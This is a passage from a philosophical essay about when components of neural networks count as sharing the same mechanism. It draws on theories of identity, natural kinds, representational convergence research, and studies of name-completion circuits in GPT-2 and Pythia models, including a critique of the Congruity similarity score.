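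A perspectivalist who denies that computation exists independently of perspectives might call it a useful fiction, but that doesn't explain why the fiction is so useful for predicting what computers and brains do. Alternatively, computation might really exist but only because people take perspectives, as money exists only because people treat it as money. Coelho Mollo finds this implausible, since scientists mostly assume that computers would go on computing if nobody took a perspective on them. It would also rule out in advance the theory that minds work by computing, because a mind would have to take a perspective before any computation could exist.

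His own theory relies on proper functions, the jobs a system has because of design or natural selection. If someone presses "a" and a faulty word processor displays "s", the program has made an error because its job is to display "a". A theory that mentions only causes gives no basis for calling this an error, or for deciding whether Network 1 without h2 computes XOR badly or OR perfectly. On his theory, Shagrir's device would be an AND gate if an engineer built it as one, however anyone else groups the voltages.

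But this answer makes the mechanism depend on the device's history. Suppose one engineer builds the device as an AND gate and another builds an identical one as an OR gate. If their proper functions determine their mechanisms, the two devices have different mechanisms even though no test could tell them apart. That is an odd result for a researcher who wants to know whether a finding about one device will hold for the other.

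Proper functions are also less informative about the inside of a trained network. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. If a unit that computes a + b helps the network give the right answer, it helps equally whether a researcher reads it as OR or AND. The training history may explain why the unit is there without favouring either reading.

The dilemma is also a weaker objection to the view-relative thesis than to Dewhurst's position, because a defender of the thesis can accept that perspectives reveal facts that would hold without them. Shagrir's device computes AND under one grouping and OR under the other, whether or not anyone observes it. Coelho Mollo is right that this isn't a new theory of computation, but the view-relative thesis is about when two components count as the same, and it is compatible with several theories of computation.

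### Same what?

The last argument is about language and logic. Peter Geach argued in *Identity* (1967) that it makes no sense to say that x is the same as y without saying, or at least having in mind, the same what. Applied to mechanisms, the argument runs as follows:

1. "x is the same as y" is incomplete until someone supplies a kind term.
2. "Mechanism" is too general to complete it, because it covers several kinds for which the answers differ.
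3. Therefore, "x has the same mechanism as y" is incomplete until someone supplies a more specific kind.

Geach held that the sentence is incomplete, and also that x and y can be the same F but different Gs. For example, the first and second inscriptions of "homework" in Liebesman's note would be the same word type but different word tokens. That would make identity itself relative, which is a much more radical claim than saying people should be clear about what they are comparing.

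W. V. Quine thought that relativising identity in this way meant abandoning it. In *Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis* (1950), he handled such cases by keeping one relation of identity and asking which things someone is talking about. "The first word" and "the second word" refer to different things if they refer to inscriptions, but to the same thing if they refer to word types. Whether the inscriptions are identical and whether the types are identical are separate questions, and neither answer is relative to anything.

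David Wiggins developed the logical objection, most fully in *Sameness and Substance* (1980). Suppose that a is the same F as b and that a is also a G. Then a is the same G as itself. If a and b are one thing, whatever is true of a is true of b, so b is also the same G as a. They therefore can't be the same F but different Gs. Geach could avoid this conclusion only by denying that things which are the same F must share all their properties. Most philosophers think a relation that allows such differences is a kind of similarity and not identity.

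Wiggins nevertheless partly agreed with Geach. He held that whenever a is identical to b, there is some kind of thing that both are, and that if we know the kind, we know what it takes for them to be identical. Kind terms can therefore be indispensable without making identity relative.

If Quine and Wiggins are right, the first premise is false in the strong form that Geach intended, but the argument about mechanisms does not need it. We can define a network's output type as what it shares with all networks that give the same outputs, and its swap type as what it shares with all networks that also give the same results under every swap of single hidden units, allowing for renumbering. Networks 1 and 2 have the same output type but different swap types. Both statements use ordinary identity and need no further kind term.

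The two statements don't break Wiggins's rule either. To break it, one thing would have to be both identical to and distinct from another. The output type of Network 1 and its swap type are two different things, so it is unsurprising that their properties differ. It remains unclear which of them "the mechanism of Network 1" refers to, so the relativity now lies in the word "mechanism" rather than the word "same".

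The word "size" works in a similar way. If two people are equally tall but one is heavier, the question of whether they are the same size has no answer until we specify a measurement. Explaining this doesn't require revising the logic of identity. Someone can therefore accept everything Quine and Wiggins say and still hold that sameness of mechanism is relative to a view.

A defender of the privileged-criterion thesis can accept all this too and reply that "mechanism" is more like "height" than like "size". Many words that once covered several things turned out to have one best use. People called several yellow metals gold before chemists could tell them apart, but that didn't make it a matter of choice whether two nuggets were the same metal. Logic doesn't show which kind of word "mechanism" is, so the defender would have to find a property that determines whether two mechanisms are the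 same, as atomic number determines whether two nuggets are both gold.

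## Arguments for a view-independent answer

Chemists sort metals by atomic number rather than colour because atomic number predicts much more about a metal, including its density, melting point and reactivity. If network components fall into equally informative groups, those groups could determine which components share a mechanism before anyone chooses a view.

### Groups that support prediction

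This argument assumes that some ways of grouping things support more prediction and intervention than others, regardless of what anyone thinks, and that "the same mechanism" refers to the grouping that supports the most.

Philosophers have defended several versions of the first premise. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis accepted that there is a property for every possible collection of things, but held that only a few properties are natural. Sharing a natural property makes things genuinely alike and affects what they can cause. Belonging to a network whose training ended on a Tuesday, for example, is not a natural property. Richard Boyd described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some process keeps them together. Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), counted a pattern in data as real if it allows a description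 shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Research on image recognition provides good evidence that networks contain such groups. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied units in the network InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and tested them in seven ways. Images generated to excite a unit contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. The unit also responds to artificial curves near its angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the team rotated a picture, one unit gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. The weights that feed a unit show how it assembles a curve from shorter pieces, and later units use it to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. The team also set the weights of new detectors by hand, following this account,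 and these detectors behaved much like the originals.

A unit could have passed some of these tests and failed others, so the results together look like one of Boyd's clusters. A researcher who finds a unit in another network that passes two of the tests has some reason to expect it to pass the rest. Some ways of grouping the XOR networks are also more informative than others. Someone who knows the results of all 24 swaps of single hidden units in Network 1 (twelve for each unit) can predict all 24 results in Network 3 after renumbering the units, but only 12 in Network 2.

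However, this favours grouping Network 1 with Network 3 only if the aim is to predict swaps. If the aim is to predict outputs on pairs of bits, grouping all three is better, because what we learn about one then holds for the others. If the aim is to predict what happens after adding 1 to a weight, we have to separate even Networks 1 and 3. A defender could reply that the best grouping supports the most predictions of all kinds. But finer groups support more predictions about each member and have fewer members. Grouping only networks with exactly the same weights lets us predict everything about a copy and nothing about any other network. Someone has to decide how much detail to give up for wider coverage, because nothing in the networks determines this.

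Boyd and Dennett both accepted some relativity of this kind. Boyd tied the naturalness of a kind to the needs of the discipline that uses it. Dennett allowed that two people who tolerate different amounts of error could find different patterns in the same data, and that both patterns could be real. Lewis, by contrast, offered a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. In his ranking, the properties of fundamental physics are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. But "gives the same outputs" seems to have a shorter definition than "gives the same outputs and the same results under every swap", so this ranking would favour sameness of behaviour over any criterion that also compares internal workings.

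Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability offers a way to find natural divisions without first choosing what to predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parts of a nearly decomposable system have stronger causal relations with each other than with anything outside it. One could look for such divisions in a network by comparing the sizes of its weights. In Network 1, every weight has size 1, so the network has no weak link at which to divide it. In Network 3, the weights into the hidden layer have size 2 and those out of it have size 1, so the weakest links are between the hidden layer and the output. The two networks would then have different natural parts, even though they differ only in numbering and scale. Measuring strength by the effects of swaps avoids this result, but it requires choosing which swaps to count.

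### Variables that training selects

Training might determine which variables to compare, so that no person has to choose them. If separately trained networks develop the same internal variables, those variables do not come from the observer, and a criterion for sameness of mechanism should use them. This argument needs evidence that networks do converge, and a reason to think that the variables they converge on are the ones that matter to mechanisms.

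Olah and colleagues conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. They use "feature" to mean a unit or a direction in a layer that responds to some meaningful property of the input. They had found curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, along with detectors for places where fine detail meets coarse detail, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also pointed out that finding correlated units would not be enough to establish universality, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs but are importantly different. Researchers would have to identify the same features in many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

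Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim about whole layers. They proposed that networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave three reasons: fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to perform more tasks, a larger model is more likely to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The first reason fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that small networks have fewer consistent explanations when they learn more logic gates.

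Huh and colleagues also proved that certain learners converge in an idealised world. Suppose a learner represents each observation as a list of numbers, f(x), and has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under their assumptions, the best representation satisfies

f(x) · f(y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ] + c,

where the left side is the sum of the products of matching numbers, P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions arrive at the same products.

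Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly, since no caption fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Even if the proof's assumptions held, perfect convergence of this kind would not single out any particular units or directions as the mechanism's variables, because rotating all of a model's representations leaves every product unchanged.

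To compare two models, Huh and colleagues found the items that each model represents most similarly to a given item, then calculated the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of visual tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. When the team compared vision models' representations of pictures with language models' representations of captions, better language models also had more neighbours in common with the vision models. But these scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

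Third, some of the reported convergence may come from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of error. With a fixed number of examples, measures such as CKA give higher scores to wider layers, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they could appear to converge when they don't.

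To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes about 0.14.

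Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a pair's linear CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours and 1,024 examples, the average nearest-neighbour score for a single pair of unrelated layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is far above chance but also far below full agreement. Further tests suggested that the similarity between models lies in which items are neighbours, not in how far apart they are. They therefore propose that models converge only on shared neighbourhoods, which is a weaker claim than the original hypothesis.

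This is good evidence that separately trained models have something in common, and training, rather than the task alone, may be responsible. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) finds that linear networks of a type researchers can analyse exactly can converge perfectly, although most of the settings with the lowest possible error do not match. If such networks converge, it can't be only because they have solved the task.

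### Convergence by which measure

The main difficulty is that a similarity score already contains a criterion of sameness. For example, the nearest-neighbour score for Networks 1 and 2 depends on how many neighbours we count. In Network 1's hidden layer, the nearest neighbour of (0, 1) is (1, 0), because the two inputs produce identical values, but in Network 2's, (1, 0) is the furthest of the other three inputs from (0, 1). Averaged over all four inputs, the networks share none of their neighbours if we count one per input, half if we count two, and all if we count three, since there are only three other inputs. Linear CKA gave the same two networks a score of 0.2, and CCA gave them 0.5.

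*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises this problem for the Platonic hypothesis in general. It concludes that we can't assess the hypothesis without first specifying what we are comparing and which differences to ignore. If we ignore any difference that an invertible linear map can remove, convergence can become nearly trivial for wide layers, as Kornblith and colleagues' theorem implies. If we require distances to match, models with different widths and training objectives generally can't converge.

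Other recent work also leaves open what models converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports no consensus on this question, and notes that similarity is linked to performance only under the nearest-neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global measures is ambiguous, because their global measures depend on distances while their main local measure depends only on relations. The paper therefore tests relations and distances separately at both scales.

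A defender could say that the right variables are those identified by whichever measure shows convergence after correcting for chance. But convergence is generally easier to find with coarser measures. For example, agreement about all distances implies agreement about neighbours, but not the reverse. Networks that have fully learned a task converge perfectly on its outputs, so choosing the criterion that shows the most convergence means choosing functional equivalence.

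*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the further step of inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, partly because of the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle about how to determine what something represents. If a unit responds both to dogs and to some fur coats, it might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dog or fur coat". Two models could agree on every response, and it would still be unclear which interpretation is right. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider what the models use their representations for. That would bring convergence research closer to the study of mechanisms, but it would also require researchers to specify the task.

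### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study convergence without a similarity score. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents (variables they don't observe directly). Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

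They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either part, and once we know it, the detailed motion in one part gives almost no further information about the other.

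The theorem assumes that Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition. Alice then has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. Naturalness is enough because Bob's latent must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. This includes Alice's latent, which can be recovered from either variable alone, so Bob's latent must determine it. Naturalness is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

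The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is nearly always the same in both batches, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. One bit is the uncertainty in a single fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

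This is the strongest formal support for the convergence argument, because it derives the shared variable from the world the agents are predicting. But natural latents don't always exist. For example, two bits that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. Every combination of values can occur, so only a constant can be recovered from each bit separately, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits usually agree.

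Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and this choice can determine which latents are natural. Suppose there are four bits, c, c′, d and e, where c′ always equals c and the bits are otherwise independent. If X₁ is (c, d) and X₂ is (c′, e), then c is a natural latent. If the same bits are instead divided so that X₁ is (c, c′) and X₂ is (d, e), the two parts are independent and only a constant is natural.

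The XOR networks are in the second situation if a and b are independent random bits and we take them as X₁ and X₂. The only natural latents are then constants, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer OR and AND over "a without b" and "b without a". Even where an informative natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's. That function can be arbitrarily complicated, which was also the problem with unrestricted alignment maps. And two networks could both represent the temperature but calculate it by different steps.

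### Verdicts that every view supports

Another approach is to use all the reasonable views instead of looking for the best one. Two components have the same mechanism if they count as the same on every reasonable view, and different mechanisms if they count as different on every reasonable view. Otherwise, the question has no answer. Some philosophers treat vague words this way. A man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line, while someone with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not.

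The approach has the formal advantage of sorting components into types, because if each view defines an equivalence relation, "the same on every view" is one too. It also fits how researchers gain confidence in practice. The case for curve detectors rests on seven tests that agree, and in Makou and colleagues' two-rule models, ablation and transfer tests both distinguished copying from answering from memory.

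The table below applies eight views to the XOR networks. All eight also require the same outputs on the four pairs of bits.

| View | Networks 1 and 2 | Networks 1 and 3 | Networks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on pairs of bits | same | same | same |
| Swaps of the whole hidden layer | same | same | same |
| Outputs on all real inputs | different | same | different |
| Which inputs the hidden layer merges | different | same | different |
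| Swaps of single units, in any order | different | same | different |
| Weights, ignoring numbering and scale | different | same | different |
| Swaps of single units, matched by number | different | different | different |
| Exact weights and thresholds | different | different | different |

If all eight views are admissible, every pair of the three networks is undecided. The approach still gives answers in some cases, but these are clear without a theory of mechanisms. A network that computes AND is different from all three on every view, and an exact copy of Network 1 is the same as Network 1.

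If we exclude the last two views because numbering and scale are only matters of notation, Networks 1 and 3 have the same mechanism, while the other two pairs remain undecided. If we also exclude the first two views because they ignore how the hidden units work individually, Network 2 has a different mechanism from both of the others. Every pair then has a definite answer, but the answers depend mostly on which views we chose to exclude.

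There are reasons for these exclusions, but none is decisive. Scale is more than notation when someone adds 1 to a weight, because the effect depends on the weight's scale, and an engineer who replaces whole layers has good reason to ignore single units. Admitting only the views that researchers use would make the answer depend on their habits. We could instead admit only views whose variables later components can read, but the networks' weights did not determine a single way to apply that test.

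Even so, the approach works better than a search for a single privileged criterion, because it doesn't need an exact boundary around the admissible views. Networks 1 and 3 match on any view that ignores numbering and scale, whether or not it also admits swaps of the whole layer, so someone unsure about those swaps can still conclude that the networks match. The approach is also compatible with the view-relative thesis for undecided pairs. Someone who thinks that most questions about shared mechanisms need a chosen view can accept that a few have the same answer on all reasonable views.

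### Common descent

On one proposal, two components have the same mechanism if they inherited it from a common ancestor. Biologists use ancestry in this way to call organs the same without comparing what they do. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous, meaning they descend from the same limb in a common ancestor. Components of networks can have common ancestors too, because developers often fine-tune a trained model, or train it further for a particular purpose. If two teams fine-tune copies of one model, each component in one copy has a counterpart in the other that started with identical weights.

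Whether two components share an ancestor is a historical fact that doesn't depend on a similarity score, a set of inputs or anyone's reason for asking. Renumbering the units in one copy may make it harder to discover which units correspond, but it doesn't change the history.

However, a component can lose its ancestor's function. Suppose we fine-tune a copy of Network 1 to compute OR, and training raises the threshold of h2 from 2 to 3. The copy's h2 now never fires on pairs of bits. It descends from a unit that cancelled h1 when both bits were on, so anyone who used descent to predict its function would wrongly expect it to do the same.

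A defender can distinguish the descent of a component from the descent of its mechanism, and say that the fine-tuned copy kept the unit but lost the mechanism. Biologists need a similar distinction because homologous organs can develop through quite different processes in different species. One proposal is that a cohesive core of interacting parts, called a character identity mechanism, persists while other causes of the organ's development change, and that biologists can trace this core through evolution. *Reframing research on evolutionary novelty and co-option* argues that a model of such mechanisms would also help to explain how new traits arise, and that common appeals to "deep homology" are too imprecise. Deep homology refers to cases such as the eyes of flies and mice, which differ greatly in structure but develop with the help of related genes.

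For networks, this would mean finding a causal core that both copies have kept. But to decide whether the core has survived fine-tuning, a researcher must specify which interactions belong to it and how much they may change. For example, lowering the threshold of h2 in Network 1 from 2 to 1.5 doesn't change the unit's response to any pair of bits, but does change its response to some fractional inputs. A researcher who knows where the unit came from still needs a criterion of sameness to say whether its mechanism is intact.

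Networks also have more complicated ancestry than organs usually do. Huh and colleagues note that developers can merge separately trained models of the same architecture and keep some of the abilities of each. Suppose model M merges P and Q, which have no common ancestor. A component of M then shares ancestry with its counterparts in P and Q, but those counterparts share none with each other. With merging, common descent is therefore not an equivalence relation, so it can't sort components into types without a further rule.

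Finally, common descent can't support comparisons between models trained separately from different starting weights. GPT-2 and the Pythia models have no common ancestor, and neither do the four image networks with curve detectors. Biologists call similar organs analogous when they evolved independently, as the wings of birds and insects did. The curve detectors may likewise have arisen independently because they are useful for recognising objects. If so, their ancestry doesn't make them the same mechanism, and researchers have to compare what they do and how they do it.

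## What claims of circuit reuse across models say

Claims that a circuit recurs in separately trained language models depend on the same kind of comparison as claims about curve detectors, but people usually state them briefly, as in "GPT-2 medium has the same name-completion circuit as GPT-2 small". Two readers can accept this sentence and still expect different things of the larger model.

### The parts of a reuse claim

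To check a claim that two models share a circuit, we need to know how it defines the behaviour. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model might rank "Mary" above "John" but "the" above both. It then succeeds if the task is to choose between the names and fails if the task is to produce the right next word. We also need to know which inputs the claim covers, because a circuit that works on sentences from one template may not work on a news article in which a name recurs. Finally, the claim must specify which parts to compare, how to match them and how much error to allow.

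People also leave open which models they mean. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. A finding about "the GPT-2 circuit" might be about one published model, every network with that architecture trained on the same text, or English language models in general. Some findings can't extend beyond a single instance. For example, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so if head 6 in layer 4 copies names, we have no reason to expect head 6 to do so in a retrained copy.

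"Reuse" can also mean that one model uses the same components for two tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared name completion in GPT-2 medium with Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most to either task, 25 (78%) mattered to both. These are the very same heads, whereas two models can share only a type of head. The figure depends on the cutoff, since they counted the top 2% of heads at each stage, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

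### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because no two brains are identical. They compare cells in different brains by gene expression, connections, development and other properties. Trott proposes five such "axes of correspondence" for circuits:

| Axis | What the circuits have in common | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They meet the same definition of a function | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
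| Developmental | They appear at the same point in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | The heads are halfway through both models |
| Relational | They connect to other parts in the same way | The heads feed induction heads in both |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region in both |

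Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only necessary axis. Correspondence on the other four can increase our confidence. His best example is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Induction circuits in different models perform the same function, appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and combine a previous-token head with an induction head.

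However, a match on some of these axes is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads appear at about the same time in training as successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". So heads with quite different functions can match on the developmental axis.

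The configurational axis has the opposite problem, because weights can differ without affecting behaviour. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes two heads in a two-layer Transformer that the network hardly uses. Their weights are about as large as those of active heads. The two heads account for a substantial share of the difference in weights between training runs but almost none of the difference in behaviour.

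### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of his axes, the developmental and the positional, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used 36 Pythia models, nine at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). The nine models of each size were trained from different random seeds, which are numbers that determine the starting weights. He ran each model on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in its training.

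For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. For example, if a sentence has three tokens, and the head directs 0.9 of its attention from the second to the first and 0.7 from the third to the second, its score is 0.8. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

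In all four sizes, the scores rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads had higher scores. The heads' locations were much less consistent, and Trott concludes that their timing is systematic but their location is not. In the smallest models, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

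The high correlations are less surprising given that 12 of the 16 measurements come from the first 1,000 steps, so most of each curve is flat and the last few points are high. Any two kinds of head that appear at about that time would have similar curves. The differences between model sizes are more informative because they follow a consistent pattern.

The study also measures only where heads attend. A head's contribution depends on the information it passes on and on whether later parts of the model use it. Two heads could both attend to the previous token while one passes on the word itself and the other only its part of speech. Trott acknowledges in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that identifying a head's function would require a causal intervention. His results therefore support a claim about attention patterns in 36 models, but do not show that the heads play the same role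 in them.

### One circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia

Researchers have used interventions to study name completion in several models. Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for it in GPT-2 small in 2022, under the name "indirect object identification". In the example sentence, it works as follows:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence.
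3. Name-mover heads attend to the names and copy the one they attend to most. The signal from the inhibition heads directs them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

GPT-2 small also has negative heads, which lower the probability of the names they attend to, including the right answer, and so make performance worse. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid the large penalty for being confidently wrong.

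Merullo and colleagues looked for this circuit in GPT-2 medium. They used path patching to find which heads affect the answer directly and which affect it through other heads. This method replaces a head's output with its output from another sentence, but lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. The model preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences, and they found every kind of head from the original circuit.

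They report one notable difference, which is that the negative head in GPT-2 medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the probability of that name, so it helps the model. It was the most important single head in their tests. It also depends on mostly different earlier heads than the name movers do, so it contributes to the answer by a partly separate route.

Tigges and colleagues then studied Pythia models throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. They used 70 sentences to search for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. The 70-million-parameter model did not learn the task. In the models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the team again found name movers and inhibition heads, along with copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of names that have already occurred. The copy-suppression heads help the Pythia models because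 they make the repeated name less likely. The team contrasts this with GPT-2 small, where the corresponding heads make the right name less likely.

To test whether the algorithm stayed the same during training, the team measured how much of each step the known kinds of head explained. For the final step, they divided the direct effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads on the answer by the direct effect of all heads. This share stayed above 70%, and the shares for the two earlier steps were generally above 50%. The overall shares remained steady even though individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion.

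This is good evidence that the general procedure stays the same when the heads that carry it out change. But a share of 50% leaves half of a step's effect to heads that nobody has classified, so two models could both reach that figure and differ in the other half.

Sun and Toneva take the two papers to show that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. The reported details don't divide the models so neatly:

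| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers copy the name that occurs once | yes | yes | yes |
| Inhibition heads direct the name movers | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicate-token heads take part | yes | yes | in all but the 160M model |
| Negative or copy-suppression heads lower | the right name | the repeated name | the repeated name |

If we compare only the name movers and inhibition heads, all the models have the same circuit. If we also require the suppressing heads to lower the same name, GPT-2 medium matches the Pythia models and GPT-2 small differs from them all. If we instead require duplicate-token heads, the smallest of these Pythia models differs from all the others. None of these criteria divides the models into GPT-2 and Pythia.

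Like the OR units in Networks 1 and 2, the suppressing heads perform the same operation in every case but play different roles. They lower the probability of whatever they attend to, which hurts performance in GPT-2 small and improves it in the other models.

### How the Congruity score works

Sun and Toneva's Congruity score builds on their definition of interpretive equivalence. Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation for a language model, so the score uses a sample.

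The procedure for two models, A and B, has five steps:

1. For each model, find the parts that don't matter to the task.
2. Change those parts to make variants of the model, which should still do the task in the same way.
3. Draw two variants of A and two of B, and record their internal values on the same inputs. The distance between two variants is the error that remains when a linear map converts the values of one into those of the other, and vice versa.
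4. Give one point if A's first variant is at least as close to A's second as it is to B's first. Give another point if B's first variant is at least as close to B's second as it is to A's first.
5. Repeat this for n rounds and add up the points. If the total is s, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Over ten rounds, the total s can reach 20 points. If each model's variants are always closer to each other than to the other model's, s is 20 and the score is 0. If the models use the same mechanism, a variant of A should be as likely to resemble a variant of B as another variant of A, so about half the comparisons should add a point, making s about 10 and the score about 1. If s is 15, the score is 0.5.

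Adding the two kinds of point together can hide a difference. Suppose A's variants are all at distance 1 from each other, B's are all at distance 7, and every variant of A is at distance 5 from every variant of B. The comparison for A always earns a point, because 1 is less than 5, and the comparison for B never does, because 7 is more than 5. The total is 10 points in 10 rounds, so the score is 1, even though A's variants are all closer to each other than to any of B's. Reporting the two totals separately would show this.

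### Testing the score on known algorithms

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on a task for which they could write the algorithms themselves. The network receives ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, and must output whether every number from 1 to 10 occurs exactly once. They wrote six algorithms. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

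Each procedure was turned into a Transformer, and 100 further networks were trained to follow it. These networks had two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Pairs of networks that followed the same procedure had high scores. Pairs that followed different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The score therefore detected shared procedures in networks of very different sizes. The average of 0.43 also fits the idea that "same algorithm" has no sharp boundary, since the four sorting procedures share their first step and then differ.

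### Results for name completion

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each language model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with outputs from sentences with the two names swapped. They then compared the variants on 200 sentences. The average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92.

The two exceptions were Pythia-160M, which had a raised score with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M, which had one with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but suggest that the models' name-mover heads may have similar internal values. The suppressing heads don't explain either exception. They lower the repeated name in GPT-2 medium and in all the Pythia models, so they don't explain why only Pythia-160M had a raised score with GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small they lower the other name, which should make Pythia-410M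 less similar to it.

The family averages agree with the division that Sun and Toneva took from the earlier papers, but they could also have a different explanation. Models in one family have similar designs and training data, which could make their internal values alike whatever they are doing. Another experiment gives this explanation some support. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting the next token with GPT-2 naming parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the score between two families doing the same task. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments used different inputs and methods. A better control would be a task that two models in one family are known to do in different ways, since their score should be low if it measures mechanism.

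The calibration can't rule out this explanation either, because its variants were separately trained networks with different designs. The name-completion variants were copies of one model with some of its unneeded heads altered, and such copies may resemble each other simply because they share nearly all their weights.

### Choices built into the score

A researcher can calculate Congruity without describing either model's algorithm, but they still have to choose the task, the sentences, and how little a part must matter before they may alter it. A strict limit leaves few parts to change, so the variants stay close together and even similar models may look different, while a loose limit may allow changes that alter the mechanism.

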